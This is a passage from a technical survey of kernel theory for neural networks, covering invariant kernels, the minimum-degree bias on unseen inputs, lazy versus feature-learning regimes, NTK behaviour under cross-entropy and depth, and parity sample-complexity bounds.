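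A second convolutional layer recovers some of the lost functions by allowing products of two patterns from different windows, as long as the windows are not too far apart. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Misiakiewicz and Mei cite accuracies of 80.9% for a one-layer convolutional kernel, 88.2% for a three-layer one, and 99% for trained convolutional networks.

### Augmented data and averaged outputs

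There are two ways to use a symmetry without changing the kernel. Data augmentation adds every shifted copy of every training string, with the same label. Output averaging trains on the original strings and then averages the predictions over all shifts of the input.

Mei and colleagues credit Li and co-authors with the proof in 2019 that data augmentation gives exactly the same predictions as the invariant kernel. Shifting the augmented training set only changes the order of its rows, so the solution must be shift-invariant. For such functions the penalty is the same under K and K_inv, because the eigenvalues are the same. The squared error at each original example counts d times, so regression on the augmented data minimises

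d Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + δ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖² is the penalty. This is invariant kernel regression with ridge δ/d. The invariant kernel is much cheaper to use, though. With 1,000 strings of 100 bits, augmentation needs a kernel matrix with 100,000 rows instead of 1,000.

Averaging the ordinary kernel's outputs over shifts barely helps when d is large. The kernel already recovers the low-degree part of the target almost exactly, and averaging leaves that part unchanged because it is shift-invariant. Averaging cannot recover the missing higher-degree part because shifts preserve degree.

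At d = 30, with a degree-three target ψ_O and 2,000 examples, the ordinary kernel has an estimated error of 0.81, of which 0.52 is bias and 0.29 is variance. Averaging removes nearly all the variance, which lies mostly in functions that are not shift-invariant, but it cannot reduce the bias, so the error falls only to about 0.53. The invariant kernel, trained on the same examples, has an estimated error below 0.0001.

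### The same equivalence for deep networks

*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (Misof, Kessel and Gerken, 2024) extends the result on augmentation to infinitely wide networks with many layers. It derives the NTK layer by layer for group-convolutional networks, which slide their filters over all the transformations in a group, such as shifts and rotations. When such a network's filters cover the whole domain and it ends by averaging over the group, its NTK is the group average of a fully connected network's NTK, which is the formula for K_inv with the NTK in place of K.

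A fully connected network trained on fully augmented data therefore makes the same average prediction, over random starting weights, as a group-convolutional network trained on the original data. With squared-error loss and small training steps, this holds for every input throughout training. It holds only for the average, because a single network trained on augmented data is usually not invariant. The equivalent convolutional network has full-width filters, so augmenting with shifts gives a fully connected network the saving from global pooling but not the further saving from short windows.

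Misof and colleagues tested the equivalence with finite-width networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained ordinary convolutional networks on images together with their quarter-turn rotations, and rotation-equivariant networks on the original images alone. As they averaged over more networks, the two groups' mean outputs moved closer together, even on images unlike the training data. When they used the kernels directly as predictors, a rotation-invariant kernel classified tissue images more accurately than an ordinary convolutional kernel, and a kernel invariant to three-dimensional rotations predicted molecular energies with lower error than a fully connected one. Full augmentation is impossible for continuous rotations because each example would need infinitely many copies.

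## Inputs that never appear in training: the lowest-degree answer

In the previous sections, the training inputs were a random sample of the whole domain. Suppose instead that the training set contains every string of 30 bits except those whose first two bits are both −1. These 805 million examples cover three quarters of the cube, and more data of the same kind can't help with the remaining quarter. The learner's answers there depend only on which of the functions that fit the training data it is biased towards. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) call this setting generalisation on the unseen in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*.

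### The smallest example

Let the target be x₁x₂. Every training string has x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 therefore matches every training label, but on the withheld strings it equals −3, while the target equals +1. Its squared error is 16 on those strings and 4 on average over the cube.

The fitting functions that depend only on x₁ and x₂ all have the form

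g = (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + αx₁x₂,

where Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage. As on the ring, kernel regression with zero ridge returns the fit with the smallest penalty. The penalty here is (1 − α)²(1/μ₀ + 2/μ₁) + α²/μ₂, where μ_k is the eigenvalue at degree k. For the kernel e^t on 30 bits, the best α is 0.063, and the prediction on the withheld strings is −3 + 4α = −2.75. The same kernel recovers 92% of x₁x₂ from 2,000 random strings.

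This kernel's leakage is roughly 2/d, so the prediction approaches −3 as the strings get longer. If all the eigenvalues were equal, α would be ¾ and the prediction would be 0. The answer −3 therefore comes from the bias towards low degrees.

### The degree profile and the theorem

Several fits may share the same highest degree, so Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure, the degree profile, which lists the sum of a function's squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. For majority of three bits, the profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). Two profiles are ordered by the first entry where they differ.

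For example, suppose that x₁ is always 1 in training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit the training data and have degree two, but the second has less weight at degree two and so a smaller profile. Only one fit can have the smallest profile, because averaging two different fits with the same profile gives another fit with a smaller profile. The fit with the smallest profile is called the minimum-degree interpolator, or lowest-degree fit.

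Abbe and colleagues proved that a random-feature model converges to the lowest-degree fit as the number of neurons, and then the number of bits d, goes to infinity. The theorem has these conditions:

- The target depends on a fixed number P of bits, and the same bits determine which strings are missing. The training set contains all the other strings.
- The random weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1/d.
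- The output weights have the smallest norm among those that fit, which is the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero under squared error.
- The activation function gives every degree k up to P an eigenvalue of order 1/d^k. Continuous functions that grow no faster than a polynomial qualify if their first P Hermite coefficients are nonzero.

With infinitely many neurons, the penalty on a fit is the sum of its squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue. Averaging a fit over the irrelevant bits gives another fit, because those bits affect neither the target nor which strings are missing. The averaging lowers the penalty by removing every character except those of the P relevant bits. One unit of squared coefficient at degree k adds about d^k to the penalty, which for large d is far more than any fixed amount at lower degrees adds. Minimising the penalty therefore means minimising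 the weight at the highest degree first, then at the next, as in the comparison of profiles.

ReLU fails the last condition. With these small biases, its eigenvalues at odd degrees from three up are of order 1/d^(k+1), so the kernel penalises a product of three bits about as much as a product of four. Abbe and colleagues trained random-feature models on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, using only inputs with x₁ = 1. The ReLU model replaced the first term with x₂x₃ but put equal weight on x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆. A model with activation function (1 + z)⁶ learned x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆.

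*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed the low-degree bias a year earlier for training sets in which one bit never changes. On such a set, the lowest-degree fit drops that bit from every character. Its error on the withheld half is four times the sum of the squared coefficients of the characters that contain the bit. For majority of three, this error is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2.

### How closely trained networks follow the rule

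Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on all the 15-bit strings outside a withheld region. One target was the sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits around a ring, and the withheld strings were those whose first three bits were all −1. The lowest-degree fit replaces x₁x₂x₃ with a degree-two expression and has an error of 8 averaged over the cube. The transformer's error was 8.14. The transformer also came very close to the lowest-degree fit on two other targets, x₁x₂ and a weighted sum of three products of two bits.

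Two other networks followed the rule less closely. One had four hidden layers, and the other was a wide two-layer network scaled so that its hidden features change during training. Their leakage was larger, and for the deeper one it rose with the learning rate, though it stayed below one half. When the strings grew from 15 to 40 bits, the random-feature model's leakage fell, as the theory predicts, but the trained networks' leakage stayed about the same.

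Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated the test with four-layer transformers. On x₁x₂ they reached 100% accuracy on the strings seen in training and 0% on the withheld ones. The table compares their errors with the exact errors of the lowest-degree fit, for strings spread evenly over the cube:

| Target | Withheld strings | Error of the lowest-degree fit | Measured error |
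|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | first two bits −1 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Majority of the first three bits | first two bits −1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Sum of 15 products of three neighbours | first three bits −1 | 8 | 4.00 |

An error of 1.41 on x₁x₂ corresponds to a prediction of about −1.4 on the withheld strings, so the transformers got the sign wrong but stayed well short of −3. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.48 on the last target. The two teams used different depths and learning rates, which may account for some of the difference.

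The rule can also fail in transformers for other reasons. Abbe and colleagues found that a transformer almost recovered the product of four bits, one of which never changed in training, when the string contained only those four bits. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought back the lowest-degree fit. They also tested a transformer in which each position could read only earlier positions and received no explicit information about its place in the string. On products of two bits, with one bit fixed, its leakage was about one half for two of the eight placements tested and at most 0.15 for the others.

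Zhou and co-authors found that transformers trained on the AND of all their input bits learned something other than the lowest-degree fit. As a rival account, they conjectured that the transformers learned the shortest program in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) adds support for this conjecture by extracting short programs from transformers that generalised to inputs longer than those in training. It provides little evidence about models that fail on longer inputs.

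In the smallest example, a bias towards low sensitivity favours the same answer as a bias towards low degree. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with at least one string where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity of two bits has no such string, whereas for the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 these are exactly the withheld strings.

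### Changing the answer

Ma and colleagues got a transformer to learn the true rule by adding a learnable mask to its attention, the step that combines information from different positions. At the start of training, the mask let only the relevant bits interact, and accuracy on the withheld strings for x₁x₂ rose from 0% to 100%. When they built the same pattern into the ordinary attention weights instead, it faded during training and accuracy stayed at 0%. The mask also had to start strong, since it made no difference at initial strengths of 1 and 5 and worked in only some runs at 10. The method requires knowing in advance which bits matter.

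For the sum of 15 products, Abbe and colleagues added a penalty whenever reordering the bits changed the transformer's output, and the error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The target stays the same only under shifts and reversals of the ring, so the penalty imposed more symmetry than the target has, but it still recovered most of the missing x₁x₂x₃ term.

### Strings with few minus signs

Another way to withhold part of the cube is to train only on strings with at most r minus signs. A +1 bit leaves a parity unchanged, so the number of minus signs acts as the length of the problem. Any r + 1 bits of such a string include at least one +1, so a polynomial of degree r can replace any product of r + 1 bits. Abbe and colleagues proved that exactly one polynomial of degree at most r matches any given function on these strings.

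For the parity of k bits and r = 1, the fit is x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1), which matches the smallest example when k = 2. For general r < k, the fit has constant term ±C(k−1, r), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The parity itself has no constant term, so the mean squared error over the cube is greater than C(k−1, r)². With 15 bits and r = 6, this lower bound is about nine million.

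This is the error of the lowest-degree fit. The random-feature theorem doesn't guarantee that a network finds this fit, because the theorem covers functions of a fixed few bits and the full parity depends on all of them. In experiments on 15 bits with a network of four hidden layers, the coefficient of the full parity shrank and the low-degree coefficients grew as r decreased.

A small enough training region always allows a low-degree fit. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) shows that when d hidden variables generate strings of m bits, every target has a fit of degree at most d, no matter how large m is.

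### Symbols with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, asked whether the lowest-degree rule holds when each position can take more than two values. If at least one of x₁ and x₂ equals 1 in every training example, x₁ + x₂ − 1 matches x₁x₂ whatever the other value is. Whether a model learns this lower-degree function depends on how the symbols are encoded as numbers.

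With plain integers, the rule can fail even for a constant target. Suppose the target is always 1, the first position always holds 1 in training, and every other position takes at least three values. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1, but a random-feature model with activation function (1 + z)² converges to ⅖x₁ + ⅗, so it predicts −0.2 when x₁ = −2.

This happens because each neuron's output contains a term wⱼ²xⱼ² for every position j. On the cube xⱼ² is always 1, so these terms only add to the constant. When each position can take three or more values, the terms vary from input to input, and the output weights have to cancel them at every position. The penalty for producing a constant c directly therefore rises from order one to about c²d/2. The model can also produce the constant from the neurons' biases or from x₁, each at a penalty of about c²d/4. The total penalty is smallest when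 the model produces ⅕ of the constant directly, ⅖ from the biases and ⅖ from x₁.

In experiments with 15 real-valued inputs and the same constant target, the coefficient on x₁ was 0.37 for (1 + z)², 0.43 for ReLU and less than 0.01 for the sigmoid. For the target x₁x₂, all four standard activation functions that Pushkin and colleagues tested gave fits close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. They also proved that, for any real inputs, the fit again has the lowest degree if the random weights shrink towards zero while d stays fixed. This theorem requires a polynomial activation function with no zero coefficients, and the fit may not have the smallest profile.

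Encoding symbols as roots of unity preserves the lowest-degree rule without shrinking the weights. Symbol k, out of q possible symbols, becomes the complex number exp(2πik/q), a point on the unit circle. Multiplying two symbols adds their indices modulo q, and q = 2 gives the Boolean case, with points +1 and −1. Pushkin and colleagues proved that random-feature models with complex weights converge to a fit of the lowest degree for targets that depend on a few positions. This holds because strings of these symbols form a commutative group whose characters are the averaged kernel's eigenfunctions, as on the Boolean cube. Encoding symbols as plain integers loses this structure, and the kernel mixes terms of different degree.

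Transformers broke the rule on the values −1, 0 and 1. With x₁ or x₂ always 1 in training, a transformer trained on x₁x₂ settled close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree four. On these three values, this polynomial is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂. At (−1, −1) it gives −1, where the truth is +1 and the lowest-degree fit gives −3. On a constant target with five possible values, the transformer did learn the constant, the case in which the random-feature model had failed.

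In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied one-hot encodings, which give each possible value at each position its own input coordinate. With this encoding, a wide random network's kernel depends only on the number of positions at which two inputs agree. They proved that the network's prediction for a new input is a sum of terms, one for each combination of the input's parts that occurred in training. For a new pair of symbols, only a constant and one term for each symbol remain. In the smallest example, purely additive terms give a prediction of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3.

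Such a model cannot infer that A matches C from A matching B and B matching C, because whether two items match cannot be written as a sum of one value for each item. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved as the theory predicts on tasks with this additive form.

### Training on few minus signs first

Abbe and colleagues also used the low-degree bias to design a training method called Degree-Curriculum. The network trains first on the strings with at most r₁ minus signs until its loss falls below a threshold, then on those with at most r₂, and so on up to the whole training set. For the parity of 30 bits, the lowest-degree fit on strings with at most one minus sign is x₁ + … + x₃₀ − 29, which already includes all 30 bits. Later stages add products of these bits.

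The method works because a parity of two or more bits correlates with each of its bits when inputs have mostly plus signs, whereas it correlates with none of them on uniform strings. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves more generally that if a random draw sets how often each bit is +1, a function of any fixed number of bits very probably correlates with each relevant bit, and a network can learn it from about d² examples.

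Abbe and colleagues trained on parities of 16 and 30 bits with and without the curriculum, keeping the training sets and settings the same. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed in both cases. For 30 bits, ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples.

The early stages of the curriculum have little data when the training strings are drawn uniformly at random. Of 100,000 random strings of 30 bits, only about three have four or fewer minus signs. Abbe and colleagues expect the curriculum to do better when the learner can request such strings. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that training takes fewer steps when the data include a share of strings with few minus signs. The network first trains its hidden layer on those strings alone, after which a combination of its neurons can produce the parity. It then fits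 its output layer.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) also prove, in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, that some curricula with finitely many stages fail to learn a class of functions called Hamming mixtures.

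## When a trained network stays close to its kernel

The trained networks in the previous section departed from the random-feature prediction in several ways, even on 15-bit strings. Kernel theory describes a trained network only in the kernel regime, where the NTK barely changes during training. Whether a training run stays in that regime depends on the loss function, the network's depth, the length of training, and the scale of the initial weights and outputs, including how that scale varies with width.

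### Two weights

The smallest network whose kernel can change is f = ab, which has two weights and no input. Its gradient is (b, a), so its NTK is a single number, a² + b². If both weights start at s, gradient descent with small steps keeps them equal, so the kernel is always 2f.

With s = 10, the output starts at 100, and moving it to 101 raises the kernel from 200 to 202. With s = 0.1, the output starts at 0.01, and moving it to 1.01 raises the kernel from 0.02 to 2.02, a factor of 101. If the loss is squared error and the targets are 101 and 1.01, the linear approximation is almost exact in the first case. In the second case, the network reaches half its target value in 2.3 units of time, while the approximation takes 34.

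Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a general test. Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot before the gradients of the output change much. For squared error, this is guaranteed when

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

where f₀ is the initial output, y is the target, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For f = ab and a target one unit away, the left side is 1/(2s²), which is 0.005 for s = 10 and 50 for s = 0.1.

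Multiplying the output by a large factor α has the same effect as starting with large weights. For example, the model α(ab − s²) starts at zero, and ab has to move by only 1/α to raise the output by 1. With s = 0.1 and α = 10,000, that move increases the kernel by 1%. Chizat and colleagues proved that for any smooth model with zero initial output, the gap between the model and its linear approximation over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The theorem does not require the model to have many weights.

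### Width and the factor in front of the sum

Jacot and colleagues' theorem can give the impression that width alone puts a network in the kernel regime. What matters is how the output scales with width. Take N pairs of weights and let f = c Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ. Half the pairs start at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), so the output starts at zero. Training multiplies the weights of the first kind by e^τ and those of the second by e^(−τ), for a τ that grows as the output rises, so

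f = cN sinh 2τ and kernel = 2c²N cosh 2τ.

When the output reaches 1, the kernel has therefore grown by a factor of √(1 + 1/(cN)²). If c = 1/√N, the kernel grows by 0.5% for 100 pairs and 0.005% for 10,000, and each weight moves by about 1/(2√N). If c = 1/N, then at every width the kernel grows by 41% and each weight changes in size from 1 to either 1.55 or 0.64.

Chizat and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer networks. If cN grows without limit as the width N increases, training becomes lazy. With c = 1/N, the network approaches the mean-field limit, in which the neurons keep moving. In an experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and a target computed by three neurons, test error rose with width for c = 1/√N but stayed close to zero for c = 1/N.

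Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to networks of any depth. They considered every way of scaling each layer's weights, initial values and learning rate by powers of the width. Some choices make the activations or outputs blow up as the width grows, and others leave the function unchanged by training. They proved that for every other choice, in the infinite-width limit, either the last hidden layer's features change during training or training is gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

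PyTorch's default scaling leads to a kernel limit because it needs a learning rate proportional to 1/N, where N is the network's width, to keep training stable. Yang and Hu proposed a modified scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, which lets every layer's weights move as much as they can while training stays stable. On a word-analogy task, the embeddings in the NTK limit were essentially random. The infinite-width limit of the modified scaling, which learns features, beat both the NTK limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened.

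In every feature-learning limit of this kind, the network starts as the zero function, so it initially lacks both the random Gaussian table that an untrained wide network computes under NTK scaling and the simplicity bias that goes with that table.

### Cross-entropy and long training

With squared error, training can stop once the outputs match the labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such stopping point. For an example with label +1 and network output f, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)). This is positive for every finite f, so gradient descent keeps raising f, which can grow without limit only if the weights do.

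Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, show that the NTK approximation eventually fails in classification at every finite width. If the kernel of a ReLU network stayed close to its infinite-width limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs would stay above some positive number, which would drive every training output to infinity. The weights, and with them the kernel, would then grow without bound, contradicting the assumption. They conclude that for some pair of inputs, the kernel's largest deviation from its infinite-width limit over training is at least λ₀/(2n²), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on the n training inputs. This lower bound does not depend on the width.

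The theorem is about unlimited training time, and the deviation can take very long to appear. If the paired model with c = 1/√N trains on a single example with label +1, its kernel doubles when the output f reaches √(3N), or 173 for 10,000 pairs. Because the gradient of the loss shrinks like e^(−f), this takes around 10⁷⁵ units of time. Real networks drift much sooner. Yu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points around a circle, with alternating labels. Within 10,000 epochs, the outputs at all six points had moved far from zero and the kernel had changed visibly. Yu and colleagues have not proved that the kernel goes to infinity.

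Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identified two conditions under which a wide network trained with cross-entropy stays in the kernel regime. One is a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. The other is a target that gives every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing, which might lower the correct class's probability from 100% to 90%. The loss is then minimised at a finite output. In the paired model with a 90% label, that output is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and with 100 pairs the kernel grows by only 2.4% by the time the network reaches it. They proved that, under either condition, the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks at every training time roughly as one over the square root of the width.

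They repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on telling odd from even handwritten digits. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels. With label smoothing it settled, but far from its starting value, and with a small weight penalty it hardly changed. The result restores a kernel description of classification, but not the risk formula from the ring, which is specific to squared error. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) points out that practitioners also use such weight penalties outside the kernel regime, where the kernel arguments for them don't hold.

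Long training can also end the kernel regime under other losses. Yang and Hu cite a toy model in which a large learning rate moves a network out of the kernel regime after a time proportional to the logarithm of its width. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts that explain grokking as a delayed move from kernel-like training to feature learning.

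### Large depth

The NTK of a ReLU network loses almost all information about its inputs if the width goes to infinity first and the depth L afterwards. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) shows that, for inputs of length one and a kernel scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, the kernel between any two different inputs tends to ¼, with an error of order 1/L.

In this limit, on a finite domain and with zero ridge, the kernel fits the n training labels and predicts the sum of those labels divided by n + 3 for every unseen input. If 60 of 100 labels are +1 and 40 are −1, the prediction is 0.19 everywhere else. All the eigenvalues except the constant function's are equal, so the kernel has no bias toward slow waves or low degrees.

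St-Arnaud and colleagues show that predictions can still distinguish inputs if training stops early and the depth is at most of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features of two nearby training inputs after one hidden layer. For two strings of d bits that differ in one place, this limit on depth is of order √d.

In finite-width networks, the behaviour of the NTK depends on the ratio of depth to width. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proves that for a ReLU network with random weights, the standard deviation of the NTK and its average change in the first training step both grow exponentially with this ratio. When depth and width are comparable, the kernel therefore varies with the random initial weights and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) extends the analysis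 to initial weight scales at which gradients shrink or grow with depth.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that finite-width corrections scale as depth divided by width, so they are manageable when that ratio is small. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated the first-order corrections to the NTK's statistics and found that they matched randomly drawn networks of width about 20 or more.

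In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) took a different limit, in which the depth goes to infinity and shortcut connections carry the outputs of widely separated layers straight to the final output. The resulting kernel does not degenerate and, under certain conditions, stays fixed during training. In their experiments it performed about as well as the usual NTK.

### Comparisons with trained networks

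Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they scaled its output by 10 million to make training lazy. Fixed features alone do not explain this gap, since Chizat and colleagues cite a random-feature method that reached 84.2% on the same dataset. The lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly. They attribute this to a kernel with very uneven eigenvalues, since small eigenvalues make training slow.

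Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared networks and kernels that could all fit their training data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses, using squared error and the NTK scaling, and compared it with its infinite-width NTK and with the NTK of the same finite network at its random start. The test error of each fell roughly as a power of the number of examples:

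| Model | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network at its start | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels and when the learning rate or optimiser changed. With a fixed training set, widening the network first improved it and then made it worse, moving its error towards that of the infinite-width NTK. Vyas and colleagues note that networks are equivalent to kernels only when the width is much larger than the number of examples, whereas in practice it is usually much smaller. The networks that matched the kernel formula on the ring and the 8-bit cube had 500 neurons per layer, and each domain contained only 256 inputs.

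Vyas and colleagues also extracted the network's NTK at intervals during training and used each version as a fixed kernel on the full training set. The kernels kept improving through most of training, contrary to earlier reports that the NTK settles after a few epochs.

But a kernel can change without becoming more useful. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that existing measures of feature learning capture how much a network's features change, which is separate from how much the change helps. They measure the benefit as the NTK's test error minus the network's. On CIFAR-10, the network and the NTK had similar errors up to about 10,000 examples.

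They then trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing to generalise. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed by similar amounts with both. On a synthetic task, the kernel changed more with true labels, but this difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, while the test error stayed about the same. The shuffled-label experiments show that a large change in the kernel doesn't imply good generalisation. A network's NTK must still change for the network to beat the kernel, because a network whose NTK never changes makes exactly the kernel's predictions.

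### The dispute over features and transfer

The Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that the NTK cannot account for what makes networks useful. (GP stands for Gaussian process, the corresponding limit for random networks.) In the NTK limit, neurons don't change during training, so a neuron that detects cars would have to already exist at random initialisation. The post concludes that the NTK also cannot explain transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a second from little data.

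johnswentworth objected that if training changes the output, it should change the neurons for the same reason. The poster replied that the gradient reaching each of N neurons is of order 1/√N, so the change in each neuron shrinks to zero as N grows, but their combined effect on the output does not. The poster answered a further objection, that this covers only one training step, by saying that the original NTK paper proves it for any number of steps.

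A stronger objection was that useful features may be combinations of many neurons, which could change even if no single neuron does. The poster conceded that some combinations change, such as the one the output layer computes, but argued that almost all others do not. The paired model illustrates both points. With c = 1/√N, the N weights aᵢ together move a distance of about ½ at any width. This is enough to move the output by 1, but it is negligible next to the full weight vector's length of √N, and the kernel stays nearly fixed.

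St-Arnaud and colleagues make a similar objection. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and found that the last layer's feature vector moved by 4.9 on average at width 10,000 and by 10.6 at width 30,000, although no single neuron moved much. They also argue that the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors changes during training even at infinite width. Yang and Hu divide this inner product by the width, so a change of fixed size vanishes in the limit. The experiment is also some way from the limit, because the largest change in a single neuron should have fallen with width but rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

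On transfer, johnswentworth pointed out that training on one task changes the starting point for the next, which can change the solution. The poster accepted this but called it the minimal amount of transfer possible. Suppose a kernel model has learned a table f exactly and then trains with zero ridge on a few examples of a new table g. Its error on g equals the error of learning g − f from scratch, which is zero if g = f and four times the error without the first task if g = −f. In the ten-point ring example with four labels, learning a wave of frequency 1 first raises the estimated error on a wave of frequency 2 from 0.625 to 0.85. A kernel model can therefore reuse an old answer, but not a shared feature that the two tasks use differently.

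The poster also cited a study that compared trained networks with their own NTKs. The networks were more accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Widening them narrowed the gap but did not close it. After reading this, johnswentworth moved moderately towards the view that NTK models don't learn features.

Another commenter asked whether networks are still biased towards simple functions in the kernel limit. The poster distinguished the claim that every function with high probability at random initialisation is simple from the claim that every simple function has high probability. Only the first has a proof. The parity of all the bits is a counterexample to the second for any kernel whose eigenvalues fall with degree.

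## Parities and staircase functions: where fixed features need too many examples

The parity of k chosen bits depends only on those bits, so little is left to learn once a learner has identified them. A fixed-feature model cannot search for them because its features are set before it receives any labels. With 40 bits and k = 3, the same features have to work for all 9,880 possible parities.

### The counting bound

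Take a kernel that treats all bits alike, such as the averaged kernel of a fully connected network, and n random training strings. Reordering the bits changes neither the kernel nor the distribution of the training set, so every parity of k bits has the same learnability. Learnabilities of characters are never negative, and by the conservation law they add up to at most n. If C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits from d, each k-bit parity therefore has

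learnability ≤ n / C(d, k) and error ≥ (1 − n / C(d, k))².

For d = 40, k = 3 and n = 1,000, the learnability is at most 1,000/9,880 = 0.101 and the error is at least 0.81. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

A geometric argument gives a little more without needing the symmetry. Kernel regression returns a linear combination of the n functions K(·, xᵢ), so its predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on the target. The 9,880 parities are orthonormal, so the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most n. The average error over all the parities is therefore at least 1 − n/C(d, k), which is 0.90 here. The same bound holds for a model with N random neurons, with N in place of n. Simon and colleagues note that their conservation law is closely related to a dimension bound of this kind by Hsu.

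Adding lower-degree terms to the target does not help. Even if the learner could use every function of degree below three in addition to its n kernel functions, the kernel functions would add at most n dimensions, so the average error on the degree-three part would still be at least 0.90.

Actual kernels do worse than the bound. For the kernel e^t on 40 bits, the formula from the ring gives a three-bit parity a learnability of 0.04 and an estimated error of 1.4 at 1,000 examples.

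The bound gives no useful limit for the parity of all d bits, since there is only one such parity. Simon and colleagues use Yang and Salman's ordering of the eigenvalues instead. If d is odd, the full parity has the smallest eigenvalue of the 2^(d−1) odd-degree characters. It therefore has the smallest learnability among them, at most n/2^(d−1). To get its error below ¼, a kernel needs at least 2^(d−2) examples, a quarter of the table. This argument is less rigorous than the count for k-bit parities, because it uses the approximate formula to get from eigenvalues to learnabilities.

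A small sample contains enough information to identify the right three bits. A wrong choice of three bits matches the label of each random example with probability one half. After 30 noiseless examples, the chance that any of the 9,879 wrong choices still fits is less than one in 100,000. A program that tries every triple would find the right one almost at once.

### Two relevant bits

The counting bound concerns squared error, and a model with a large squared error can still classify well. For example, a prediction of 0.1 times the parity has a squared error of 0.81 but the right sign on every string. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) ruled this out for the NTK in a problem with two relevant coordinates. The first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1, with all four cases equally likely. The other d − 2 coordinates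 are random bits. The label equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so this is a two-bit parity rotated by 45 degrees.

With up to d² examples, every combination of the functions K(·, xᵢ) provably misclassifies a constant fraction of inputs. A two-layer ReLU network with at least four neurons has an error rate of at most order √(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Four neurons can solve the problem by computing max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂).

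The network in this theorem is the one that globally minimises cross-entropy plus a very small weight penalty. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches this minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under smoothness conditions that ReLU does not meet. They do not show that ordinary gradient descent reaches it. Glasgow closed much of this gap in 2023 by proving that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, learns the two-bit parity with close to the best possible number of examples.

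### How a gradient finds the relevant bits

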